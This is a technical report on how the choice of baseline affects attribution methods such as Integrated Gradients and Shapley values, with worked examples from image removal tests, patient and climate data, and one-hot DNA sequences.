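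*FRInGe* reports results for six networks and ten competing methods. Its clearest advantage is on MAS-Insertion, which measures how closely the size of the attributions matches the changes in the network's confidence as pixels return. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the six networks. On ResNet-18, for example, it scored 0.597 and IG scored 0.443. In the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the best competitor was BlurIG, a version of IG whose path gradually blurs the photograph. On ResNet-18, BlurIG's insertion score was 0.563, compared with 0.492 for FRInGe and 0.415 for IG. The paper suggests, plausibly, that BlurIG did well because the tests also removed pixels by blurring.

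### The baseline inside the test

BlurIG's result fits a pattern in which baselines do well on tests that replace pixels in a similar way. Blurred baselines did well for Sturmfels and colleagues when the test blurred pixels, and noise baselines beat the zero baseline in a test that filled patches with noise. A removal test has to replace the pixels it removes with some value, so it also depends on a choice of baseline.

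For a linear model $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, replacing pixel $i$ with the value $c$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - c)$, which is also the pixel's IG score with baseline $c$. The best deletion order takes the largest drops first, so IG gets the best possible result whenever its baseline equals the value the deletion test substitutes.

A crude detector of black animals with white patches might give a black pixel a weight of −2 and a white pixel a weight of 1.

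| Substitute value | Drop from replacing the black pixel | Drop from replacing the white pixel | Pixel that should rank first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0 | 1 | white |
| Grey (0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | black |
| White (1) | 2 | 0 | black |

A deletion test that replaces pixels with black leaves black pixels unchanged, so it gives higher scores to attribution maps that ignore them. The test therefore can't reveal that a black baseline wrongly ignores black pixels that matter.

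Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a result of this kind for linear models. When the test replaces pixels with zero, the best methods are gradient × input, IG with a zero baseline, occlusion and RISE, which averages the output over many random masks. When the test adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the pixels, the best methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Their proof for noise ranks the pixels in reverse order. Positive noise brightens a pixel, so the output drops most for the pixel with the most negative weight, not the one with the highest. The main point still holds, because the best order under noise depends only on the weights and not on the pixel values.

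They found the same instability in practice. On ResNet50, a widely used network, they ran deletion tests with more than 15 attribution methods and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, and the ranking of the methods changed considerably with the substitute. Insertion rankings were more stable, but for a bad reason. An insertion test starts with an image made entirely of substitute values, and about 80% of the score came from images unlike anything in the training data. Methods that quickly make the image look normal again therefore have an advantage, whatever the substitute is. Subtracting one score from the other, as Yang and colleagues did, doesn't seem to solve the problem. When Picard and colleagues tried a closely related difference with ten substitutes, the rankings still depended on the choice of substitute.

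They propose two criteria for a good substitute. It should remove information, measured by how far the network's class scores fall as the substitute covers more of the image. It should also keep the image realistic, measured by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. No existing substitute did well on both, and those that removed more information produced less realistic images. Plain substitutes were also not neutral inputs, since the network confidently assigned a class to most images made up entirely of one.

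Filling the gap with a realistic background can preserve the evidence it is meant to remove. Picard and colleagues describe a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow around them. An inpainting program replaces the snow with more snow, and when it removes the dog, it adds snow there too.

Picard and colleagues therefore compute a separate substitute image for each network. They search for an image that sets all activations just before the network's last layer to zero, so that only that layer's constants affect the class scores. They hold the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the data and change only how the frequencies line up, which keeps the texture roughly natural. The images look very different across networks. In their tests, this substitute achieved a better trade-off than existing ones.

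That result calls for some caution because the search comes close to optimising the two measures directly. Class scores will be low when the activations that feed them are zero. The distance to real images is also computed from the network's activations, and Picard and colleagues note that an image with zero activations can't be farther away than the training image with the smallest activations. If the computed image were used as the baseline, IG would also give zero attribution to any pixel that matched it.

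Hooker and colleagues delete the top-scoring pixels from every image in the data set and train a new network on what is left, so that the network isn't tested on unfamiliar images. If accuracy falls a lot, the map found useful pixels. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that this test can give a correct map a low score. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only the first, a new network can learn to use the second when the first is deleted, and accuracy stays high. The test measures what information the data contain more than what the original network uses.

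For a clearer test, Sturmfels and colleagues used a version of the MNIST digits in which the brightness of the top left corner reveals the digit, rising in equal steps from 0 for the digit 0 to 255 for the digit 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the corner confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, while an edge detector highlighted the handwritten digit, which most people would have found more convincing. IG with a black baseline would have failed for the digit 0, because the corner is black in those images and would always have received a score of exactly 0.

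## Patient records and climate data, where zero is a real measurement

Suppose a laboratory reports a patient's blood sugar as 0. That level is soon fatal, because the brain runs mainly on glucose, so an accurate model would predict a very high risk. With a zero baseline, blood sugar would still get an attribution of exactly 0.

Suppose a crude model computes a risk score $f(g) = |g - 90|/10$, where $g$ is blood sugar in milligrams per decilitre and 90 is a normal fasting value. The score rises as blood sugar moves away from 90 in either direction. Because $g$ is the model's only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal $f(g)$ minus the score at the baseline.

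| Blood sugar | Risk score | Attribution, baseline 0 | Attribution, baseline 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| 90 | 0 | −9 | 0 |
| 180 | 9 | 0 | +9 |
| 270 | 18 | +9 | +18 |

A reading of 180, which would suggest badly controlled diabetes, also gets 0 in the third column. The risk falls by 9 and then rises by 9 as the reading goes from 0 to 180, so the changes cancel. The healthy patient gets −9, which is correct but useless because the comparison is with a dying person.

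A black image can pass for an empty one, but a blood sugar of 0 is the lowest possible reading, and no doctor would take it for a missing one. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, warn climate scientists about the same problem, since 0 °C is an ordinary temperature.

### Average readings and tests that nobody ordered

Analysts usually standardise laboratory values before feeding them into a neural network, so zero represents the average. If the average blood sugar in the data is 110 and the standard deviation is 40, a reading of 110 becomes 0 and a fatal reading of 0 becomes −2.75. The fatal reading now differs from a zero baseline, but the average reading matches it and receives an attribution of zero.

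An average reading is not always healthy. In a diabetes clinic, the average blood sugar might be 180, and a patient with exactly that reading would get a score of 0 for blood sugar. If the analyst had standardised with data from the general population, where the average might be 100, the same patient would get a score of $9 - 1 = +8$, even though the model computes the same risk in both cases.

Missing values cause a different problem. Doctors order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection, so a missing lactate value suggests that the doctor saw no sign of it, and a model can learn from this. If a program fills the gap with 0 after standardising, the untested patient looks like a tested patient with an average result, and a zero baseline gives lactate no attribution. If the program fills the gap with 0 before standardising, and the average is 2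 with a standard deviation of 1, the entry becomes −2. Lactate can then get a nonzero score, but a reader will probably think the patient's lactate was very low.

Analysts often fill gaps with a typical value instead. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, a working paper on the choice of baselines, Hentschel (2026) fills gaps in a table of house sales with each column's median, then standardises the columns. The filled-in entries end up close to zero unless the column is very skewed, so a zero baseline will give them little attribution.

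A common remedy is to add a column that records whether the value is missing. Let $z$ be the standardised lactate result, with 0 for untested patients, and let $m$ be 1 if the result is missing and 0 otherwise. A linear model might compute

$$f = 0.8\,z - 1.5\,m,$$

so it lowers the risk by 1.5 when nobody ordered the test. The analyst could equally well have called the column "tested" and swapped the 0 and the 1. With $t = 1 - m$, the same model is $f = -1.5 + 0.8\,z + 1.5\,t$. The attributions with a zero baseline are:

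| Patient | Lactate result | Column "missing" | Column "tested" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Tested, average result | 0 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Tested, one standard deviation above average | +0.8 | 0 | +1.5 |

The extra column lets the model distinguish a missing result from an average one, but coding it as 0 and 1 repeats the problem of the vaccination record. With a "missing" column, the explanation for an untested patient shows that the lack of a test lowered the risk, but the explanation for a tested patient leaves out the doctor's suspicion, which raised the risk by 1.5 compared with an untested patient. With a "tested" column, the untested patient's explanation is blank. Coding the column as −1 and 1 would give −0.75 to untested patients and +0.75 to tested ones, but it would compare every patient with a baseline halfway between tested and untested, which no real patient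 can match.

The two columns also depend on each other, since a missing test cannot have a high result. A Shapley method that switches one column at a time ignores this. If the baseline is a tested patient with high lactate and the actual patient had no test, switching the "missing" column first produces a patient with no test and a high result. The training data contains no such patient. Switching both columns together as a single feature avoids the problem. Adding up the scores afterwards, as Hentschel does for the columns that represent one category, makes the explanation shorter, but the calculation still includes impossible patients.

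### Filling in absent features for the Shapley value

The Shapley value needs the model's output when only some features are known, and somebody has to decide what to put in place of the others. If $S$ is the set of known features, Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish these definitions of $v(S)$:

- A fixed baseline supplies the unknown values: $v(S) = f(x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}})$.
- Other rows of the data set supply them, and the method averages the outputs: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[f(x_S;\, x'_{\text{rest}})\big]$. This is Random Baseline Shapley.
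- Only rows that agree with the patient on the known features count: $v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\,|\,X_S = x_S\big]$. This is the conditional version.

Ten patients are enough to show the difference. One feature records a diagnosis of diabetes and the other a prescription for insulin.

| | No insulin | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes recorded | 4 patients | 1 patient |
| Diabetes recorded | 1 patient | 4 patients |

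The model returns 4 for a patient with recorded diabetes and 0 for anyone else, so it ignores insulin. For a patient with both, the three methods calculate:

| | Fixed baseline (0, 0) | Whole data set | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$, nothing known | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| $v$, only diabetes known | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $v$, only insulin known | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| $v$, both known | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Score for diabetes** | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
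| **Score for insulin** | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

The expected output for patients on insulin is 3.2 because four of the five have diabetes, and $4 \cdot 4/5 = 3.2$. Insulin raises the expected output from 2 to 3.2 if it comes first in the order and changes nothing if it comes second, so its average contribution is $(1.2 + 0)/2 = 0.6$.

For a patient who neither has diabetes nor takes insulin, the scores are (0, 0) with the fixed baseline of zero, (−2, 0) with draws from the whole data set and (−1.4, −0.6) with conditional draws. Both kinds of draws show that the absence of a diabetes diagnosis lowered the output, but the fixed baseline does not.

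Drawing from the whole data set can mean drawing complete records or drawing each feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider a model that multiplies two yes-or-no features, in a population where half the people have both and half have neither. The average output is 0.5 with complete records, but drawing each feature separately breaks the link between them and lowers the average to 0.25. For a person with both features, this raises each feature's score from 1/4 to 3/8.

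Researchers disagree about insulin's score of 0.6. Sundararajan and Najmi count it as a failure, because a feature that the model ignores should score zero. They worry that an analyst auditing a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature. They also trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional version gave nonzero scores to the other seven.

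Hentschel summarises other researchers' case for the conditional version. They argue that explanations should rely only on combinations of values that occur in reality, which draws from the whole data set don't guarantee. In a table with sex and pregnancy, such draws would produce pregnant men, and the model's output for a pregnant man is little more than a guess. This is a good reason to distrust some scores from mixed-up rows, but the model still doesn't use the insulin record. The 0.6 measures how much knowing that record helps somebody guess the model's output.

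The conditional version also has a practical weakness when every patient's blood pressure, weight and blood values are unique to several decimal places. Once one feature is known, only the patient's own row matches, so whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the patient's output and the average output. Averaging over all orders then gives every feature the same score. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes records, all ten features received identical attributions. They also tried treating readings as equal if they were within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other. This helped, but the scores depended on which width they chose.

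### Comparing baselines on tables

In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment on tabular data much like the one Sturmfels and colleagues ran on photographs. Their five data sets covered movement sensors, credit-card fraud, crime in American communities, spam emails, and defendants' risk of reoffending (COMPAS). They applied DeepLIFT, IG and Deep SHAP, which approximates the Shapley value layer by layer, to a network with one hidden layer. They applied Kernel SHAP to a support vector machine, a classifier that isn't a neural network.

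The deletion test replaced the highest-scoring features with random noise and measured how far the F1 score fell. F1 combines the share of positive predictions that are wrong and the share of positive cases the model misses.

No baseline was consistently best. On average across the data sets, a constant, a blurred copy of the row, Gaussian noise around the row and a sample of training data all did reasonably well. Uniform noise and the most distant valid row did worse, often little or no better than a random comparison. For photographs, by contrast, uniform noise was among the better baselines. All the baselines performed equally well on credit-card fraud, but Haug and colleagues advise caution about that result because 99.8% of the cases belong to one class.

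They suggest that a baseline works better the more closely it resembles real data. This fits the poor results for uniform noise and distant rows, both of which can describe people who don't exist, but it explains the success of Gaussian noise less well. They argue that many natural quantities follow a normal distribution, but their noise is centred on the row they are explaining, not on the average of the data.

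The good result for the constant is also hard to interpret because Haug and colleagues don't report its value. If it was zero, it represented the average of every measured quantity, because they had standardised those columns. That might be why it performed about as well as the sample of training data. For the categorical columns, which they encoded as integers, zero would have represented an arbitrary category. They say that a zero baseline makes no sense for a feature with the categories 0, 1, 2 and 3, but they kept such columns because the results hardly changed.

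*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) asked whether the choice of baseline matters to the people who read the explanations. It compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including ones with a zero baseline, an average baseline, draws from the data and conditional draws. On five data sets about financial, medical and similar risks, no version came first on every measure. The zero baseline did best in a deletion test, but its scores agreed poorly with those of the versions that draw on real data.

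They then showed the explanations to 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. No version made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but the explanations consistently made them more confident. Most of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, so they had little to gain from this result. If doctors respond the same way, a 0 next to a test that nobody ordered could make them more confident in a decision without making it more accurate.

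### One temperature map and four comparisons

Mamalakis and colleagues consider the choice of baseline useful, because researchers can use different baselines to answer different scientific questions. They used 80 simulations of the Earth's climate from 1850 to 2100. A network received a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation, divided into 10,512 cells, and had to predict the global average temperature for that year, averaged over all 80 simulations. Averaging over the simulations removes random variation such as El Niño, a temporary warming of the tropical Pacific. The network therefore has to detect the lasting effects of causes such as greenhouse gases in a single noisy map.

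They explained the prediction for one map of the year 2022, for which the network returned 15.4 °C. IG and Deep SHAP gave nearly the same results for each of four baselines:

| Baseline map | Prediction for the baseline | Sum of the attributions | Most important regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | about 0 °C | 15.4 °C | the zone from 55° south to 55° north, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
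| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the map compares the Earth with a planet at 0 °C everywhere, so it mostly highlights the heat in the tropics and subtropics. Most climate scientists already know that this heat keeps the Earth from being frozen. The comparison also depends on the temperature unit. If the simulations had stored temperatures in kelvin, a baseline of zero would have represented a planet at −273 °C.

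The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the attribution compares 2022 with the nineteenth century, but not when the baseline is 0 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues use this example to show how an undeclared baseline can make scientists overlook a region. The Himalayas probably rank lower with the 0 °C baseline because average temperatures in high mountains are not far from freezing. The same may apply to the cold Southern Ocean.

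Other low scores in the study have a different cause. The Arctic has warmed a great deal since the nineteenth century but receives little attribution, and a strong El Niño in the 2025 map receives almost none. In both cases the distance from the baseline is large, so the network's slopes must be small. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that the network has learned not to rely on these regions because temperatures there vary so much. They print a map of the distances beside the attributions, so a reader can see whether a region scores low because the network makes little use of it or because it matches the baseline.

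The study covers only one map and one kind of network, although a network with 12 hidden layers instead of two gave very similar results. Its argument about classifiers is less convincing. Mamalakis and colleagues claim that classifiers should need only one baseline, containing no information, because the classes already determine the question being asked. But a rejected loan applicant can ask why the bank's model didn't accept the application, or why it treated the application differently from those of other people the same age. Hentschel points out that questions like these call for different comparison groups, such as the accepted applications or one part of the population.

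### Choosing a baseline by its prediction

A baseline can also be chosen by the model's output, rather than to represent a particular input such as an average patient or an earlier climate. Izzo and colleagues (2020) proposed baselines that lie on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class. If a hospital treats everybody with a risk above 50%, the baseline would be a patient with a risk of exactly 50%, and the attributions would explain why a given patient falls above or below that threshold.

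Hentschel instead calls a prediction neutral if it is the best guess about somebody given no information about them. This is the average outcome for a number such as a price, and the share of each class in the population for a classifier. If 3% of patients develop the infection, the neutral risk is 3%. A patient with a risk of 10% is well above that, so the attributions add up to a positive number. If neutral means the decision boundary, the same patient is far below it and the sum is negative. The decision boundary seems better for explaining a treatment decision, and the average for explaining what is unusual about a patient.

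Finding a neutral input means solving $f(x') = f_0$, where $f_0$ is the neutral output. With one feature this may have a single solution. With two features it is one equation with two unknowns, so the solutions usually form a line or a curve, and with a hundred features there are vastly more. Hentschel illustrates this with the model

$$f = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2,$$

where both features have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2, but the average input (0, 0) gives an output of 1, so the average patient isn't neutral. The inputs (1, 2), (0, 1), (2, 1) and (3, −2) are.

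*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* describes a simple search for points on a decision boundary. The search starts from any point in the data and moves towards a randomly chosen example of the class with the lower predicted probability. It takes larger steps when the probability is further from 50%. When the predicted class changes, the search moves towards an example of the other class, and it stops when the probability reaches 50%. Repeating the search produces many boundary points in the region where the data lie, and the user picks the one closest to the patient's data.

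Hentschel avoids picking one point. His method gives every record in the training data a weight that depends on how close its prediction is to neutral,

$$w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac12\left(\frac{f(x_i) - f_0}{\tau}\right)^2\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ restricts the comparison to records that are more nearly neutral. It then adjusts the weights slightly so that the weighted average prediction is exactly $f_0$, and averages IG over the records with these weights. Expected gradients would give every record the same weight. For Shapley values, Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, proposes the same kind of comparison group.

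Hentschel tried the method on 2,930 house sales in Ames, Iowa. Feature importances averaged over many houses correlated at 0.996 with those from expected gradients. For individual houses, though, the most important feature differed in roughly 17 to 20% of cases when he compared his method with expected gradients and with an average-house baseline. Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds, compared with 18.7 seconds for expected gradients, because his method needed only about 120 nearly neutral houses as baselines. The results don't show that the new explanations are better, because Hentschel treats his own attributions as the correct target and counts any departure from them as bias.

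### The nearest neutral point and the sign of a score

Choosing the closest point on the boundary has a side effect on the signs of the scores. Suppose a risk score is

$$f = 2\cdot\text{blood sugar} - 1\cdot\text{kidney function},$$

with both features standardised and the decision boundary at 0. A patient with values of 2 and 1 scores $4 - 1 = 3$. The average patient and the nearest boundary point are both neutral, but they lead to different explanations:

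| Baseline | Its values | Score for blood sugar | Score for kidney function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average patient | (0, 0) | +4 | −1 |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.8, 1.6) | +2.4 | +0.6 |

The patient's kidneys work better than average, which lowers the risk, so kidney function gets an attribution of −1 with the average baseline. With the nearest boundary point as the baseline, it gets +0.6, because the patient at that point has even better kidneys.

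No feature of a linear model can get a negative score this way when the patient's own score is above zero. The shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so $x_i - x'_i = f(x)\,w_i/\sum_k w_k^2$, and multiplying by the slope $w_i$ gives

$$\phi_i = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The square removes the sign of the weight. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* accepts this and advises users to read the two factors of IG separately. For kidney function, the distance is −0.6 and the slope is −1, so the patient has lower kidney function than the neutral patient, and higher function would lower the risk. The product alone, 0.6, would not show a doctor whether the patient's kidney function is lower or higher than neutral. The direction matters in medicine, where researchers want to know whether a disease goes with a larger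 or a smaller value, such as the volume of the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease.

The closest boundary point also has an advantage, because a straight line from a distant one may cross the boundary again before reaching the patient, and IG then mixes slopes from several parts of the boundary. In the experiments behind the guidelines, the closest point produced only positive scores. But those experiments used synthetic data, and a strongly curved network could still produce a negative score because its slopes can change direction along the line.

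### A neutral output with unusual features

In the kidney example, a patient with excellent kidneys and raised blood sugar gets an exactly neutral output, but neither value is typical. A neutral output only means that the features' effects balance.

Averaging over many neutral records doesn't make each feature neutral either. In Hentschel's example, IG gives the second feature a score of $x_2 - x'_2$, whatever the first feature is. In his simulation, these scores average −0.44 with the neutral comparison group. Since $x_2$ averages 0, the comparison group must average 0.44. A patient with an $x_2$ of 0.44 therefore scores 0, and a patient with an average $x_2$ scores −0.44. Hentschel argues that this reflects how the model departs from neutrality, and the number is correct as a comparison with that group. But the value of $x_2$ that scores 0 has only moved from the average to 0.44, a less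 obvious value.

The hospital's two-feature model from earlier in the report, $f = -1 + \text{fever} - 4\cdot\text{vaccinated}$, is an extreme example. Suppose the neutral value is the population's average score, which is −4.55 when 5% have a fever and 90% are vaccinated. No patient has that score. The closest are vaccinated patients without a fever, at −5, and vaccinated patients with one, at −4. With a small $\tau$, almost all the weight goes to these two groups, split 55% to 45% so that the average is −4.55. The neutral comparison group then consists almost entirely of vaccinated people, nearly half of them with a fever.

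| Patient | Comparison | Fever | Vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever, unvaccinated | population average | +0.95 | +3.6 |
| Fever, unvaccinated | neutral group | +0.55 | +4 |
| No fever, vaccinated | population average | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| No fever, vaccinated | neutral group | −0.45 | 0 |

The neutral group works well for the unvaccinated patient, but for the vaccinated patient it gives vaccination a score of 0, even though vaccination lowers the risk score by 4. The lack of a fever then appears to be the whole explanation. A table with hundreds of columns has many more ways to reach a neutral prediction, so a single feature is less likely to have the same value throughout the group. The house price results suggest that the differences are usually modest in that case. An analyst can check by comparing each feature's weighted average in the comparison group with its average in the population.

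## DNA sequences in one-hot encoding

A strand of DNA can be written as a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Biologists train neural networks to predict from this string whether a certain protein will bind to the DNA, or how active a nearby gene will be. They then use attribution to find motifs, the short patterns that binding proteins recognise.

Numbering the letters from 0 to 3 would impose an order that they don't have, so programs use one-hot encoding instead. A sequence of length $L$ becomes an $L \times 4$ table, with a 1 in the column of the letter that is present and 0 in the other three. The sequence ACT becomes:

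| | A | C | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Gradient × input multiplies three of the four gradients at every position by zero. As *Not Just a Black Box* points out, the result is the gradient for the letter present. That gradient has no fixed meaning without the other three.

### A constant that changes no prediction

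Every row of the table adds up to 1. For any number $k$, a programmer could therefore add

$$k\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

to the model's output without changing its prediction for any real sequence, because the bracket is always zero. But the change raises all four slopes at that position by $k$, and the score of the observed letter rises with them. In a linear model, it amounts to adding $k$ to the position's four weights and subtracting $k$ from the bias.

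Suppose a linear model has slopes of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 for A, C, G and T, and the sequence has an A at this position. All the rows below give the same predictions:

| Constant added | A | C | G | T | Gradient × input for the observed A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| +10 | 10.9 | 10.7 | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
| −0.75 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.15 |
| −0.9 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0 |

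Replacing the A with the worst alternative, T, would lower the output by only 0.3, though the score of 0.9 makes the A look quite important. Subtracting the mean of the four slopes, 0.75, gives the score in the third row, 0.15, which is how much better an A is than the average letter. In the last row, the A no longer appears in the explanation.

In *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships*, Posfai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call such changes "gauge freedoms", a term from physics. An additive model of a sequence of length $L$ has $L$ of them, one per position. Data cannot determine the constants, so biologists have to fix them by convention. The third row follows the zero-sum convention, in which the four weights at each position sum to zero. The last row follows the wild-type convention, which sets the weights of a chosen reference sequence to zero, so that the other weights are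 the effects of mutations. The wild-type convention is useful for mutation experiments, but gradient × input then gives every letter of the reference sequence a score of 0.

The smallest example comes from *Gaugefixer* (Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney, 2026), which introduces software for fixing these constants in large models. The sequence has one position and two possible letters, and the output is 0 for A and 2 for B. A bias of $z$ with weights of $-z$ for A and $2-z$ for B reproduces these outputs for any $z$. Under the zero-sum convention, $z = 1$, so the bias is the average output and the weights are −1 for A and +1 for B.

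Training a network sets the constant to a largely arbitrary value. When plain gradient descent trains a linear model, each example changes the bias and the weight of the observed letter at each position by the same amount, so the bias minus the sum of a position's four weights keeps its random starting value. A penalty on large weights would remove this dependence on the starting value, but it generally changes the predictions too and need not lead to the zero-sum convention. In the two-letter example, the sum of squares, counting the bias, is smallest at $z = 2/3$, where the letters score −2/3 and +4/3.

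### The gradient correction

In *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, Majdandzic and Koo (2021) proposed subtracting the mean slope at each position. They released a longer preprint in 2022, which became *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023).

Their geometric argument starts from the requirement that the four numbers at each position add up to 1, which confines them to a flat three-dimensional region called a simplex. All training and test sequences lie on it. The network can behave erratically away from the simplex without making wrong predictions on these sequences, and the slope pointing off it may be little more than noise.

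To remove that part, take the direction perpendicular to the simplex, $n = \frac12(1,1,1,1)$, and subtract the gradient's component along it:

$$G_{\text{corrected}} = G - (G\cdot n)\,n = G - \mu\,(1,1,1,1),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the four slopes. In the example, $G \cdot n = 1.5$ and $\mu = 0.75$. The gradient has a length of about 1.52, so it makes an angle of about 81.5° with the simplex and points almost straight off it. Majdandzic and colleagues found angles above 60° at about 5–15% of positions, and above 30° at about 20–40%.

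They tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters, each planted with known motifs. Positive sequences contained three to five motifs belonging to five proteins, while negative sequences drew theirs from a pool that also included 100 other motifs. They trained four types of network 50 times each and compared corrected and uncorrected maps from the plain gradient, IG, SmoothGrad and expected gradients. One measure was cosine similarity, which is 1 when a map points in the same direction as the correct answer. Two others measured how well the scores of the observed letters separated motif positions from the rest.

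All three measures improved consistently. The 2021 paper calls the improvement "quite modest, though very consistent", whereas the 2023 paper calls it "substantial". The geometry helps to reconcile the two descriptions, because the correction has little effect at most positions but a large effect at a few. For a gradient at an angle $\alpha$ to the simplex, the correction can raise the cosine similarity by at most $1 - \cos\alpha$. This limit is 0.09 at 25° and 0.5 at 60°, and the angles at motif positions centre on zero with a standard deviation of around 25°.

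The cosine result is weaker evidence than it looks. Majdandzic and colleagues calculate the correct answer by subtracting 0.25 from each letter's probability in the planted motif, so the four true values at a position also add up to zero. The off-simplex component is perpendicular to any such answer, so removing it must raise a positive cosine similarity, whether or not the component was noise. The other two measures are better evidence because removing the component isn't guaranteed to improve them.

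The correct attribution map for real DNA is unknown, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map of 50 networks as a stand-in. They tested the correction on data about the binding of ten proteins in one human cell line. At positions with large angles, it brought the attributions closer to the average map. For two published networks, DeepSTARR and Basset, the evidence consists of pictures. Majdandzic and colleagues selected these examples from sequences that had large angles and whose motifs looked convincing after the correction.

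They recommend always applying the correction, which takes one line of code. This seems right, and the best reason is not the benchmarks but that corrected slopes don't depend on the hidden constant $k$. More generally, two networks that agree everywhere on the simplex, including the points between real sequences, have the same corrected slopes there, even if their original slopes differ.

Subtracting a mean leaves other errors, such as sudden jumps in the attribution scores. In a simulation by Shrikumar and colleagues, gradient × input scores jumped once a stretch of DNA resembled a motif closely enough, and then differed little between weak and strong matches.

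The correction also fails for a letter that never occurs at a position in the training data. Suppose G is such a letter, and the slopes are (0, 0, 1, 0), where the 1 is left over from the random starting weights. The corrected slopes are (−1/4, −1/4, 3/4, −1/4), so an observed A scores −1/4 because of a slope that training never changed. In *Representable but Unlearned*, Khodagholi and Yousefi (2026) distinguish whether an explanation is faithful to a network from whether training constrained the dependence it describes. They studied networks for chemically modified RNA, in which a filter had deleted some of the encoding's columns. Restoring the columns let the network represent interactions that it previously couldn't, but the restored features were still absent from the training inputs, and retraining reduced the mean squared error on those interactions by only 0.000017.

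### Scores for letters that are not present

The three discarded slopes are also useful. Corrected slopes of (0.15, −0.05, 0.05, −0.15) and (0.15, −0.05, −0.05, −0.05) give an observed A the same score, but under the first set a G would do nearly as well and a T would be harmful, while under the second the other three letters are equally poor. Biologists call the values for absent letters hypothetical importance scores. *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)* (2018) describes a program that groups recurring patterns of scores into motifs, and reports better results when the program is also given the hypothetical scores. For one type of score, the note advises users to make the four values at each position add up to zero.

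A more direct approach is *in silico* mutagenesis, which replaces a letter with each of the other three and records the new output. In the linear example, the changes for A, C, G and T are 0, −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) subtracts the mean of the four values. In this example the mean is −0.15, and subtracting it gives exactly the corrected slopes of 0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and −0.15.

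In a nonlinear network, hypothetical scores and mutagenesis can give different results. A hypothetical score taken from a slope assumes that the network responds to a full change of letter as it does to a very small change in the input. Mutagenesis doesn't need this assumption, and the hidden constant can't affect it because it only evaluates real sequences. However, it takes three extra runs of the network per position, or 435 for the 145-letter sequences in *Deciphering regulatory DNA sequences and noncoding genetic variants using neural network models*. It can also miss motifs that substitute for each other, as can flipping yes-or-no features one at a time.

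### Shuffled sequences as baselines

IG and DeepLIFT need a baseline sequence, and some studies still use a table of zeros. *Regression convolutional neural network models implicate peripheral immune regulatory variants*, a study of Alzheimer's disease, interprets this baseline as a sequence of unknown letters (N). Its rows add up to 0 instead of 1, so it lies off the simplex. Adding $k(s-1)$ to the network's output, where $s$ is the sum of the row at one position, doesn't change $f(x)$ for any one-hot sequence $x$ but lowers $f(0)$ by $k$. The total that the attributions must explain, $f(x)-f(0)$, therefore rises by $k$. A zero baseline makes sense only if the training data contained enough unknown letters, encoded as zeros, for the network to learn what they mean.

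*Genome-wide nucleotide-resolution model of single-strand break site reveals species evolutionary hierarchy* (2022) fills every position of the baseline with the letter frequencies 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. With the slopes from the example, IG then gives

$$0.9\,(1-0.3) - 0.7\cdot 0.2 - 0.8\cdot 0.2 - 0.6\cdot 0.3 = 0.15$$

for the position as a whole. A baseline of 1/4 for each letter also gives 0.15, and in a linear model it always matches the gradient correction. The correction thus replaces a comparison with no letter by a comparison with an average letter. Such a baseline lies on the simplex, but three tenths of an A is as impossible as half a vaccination.

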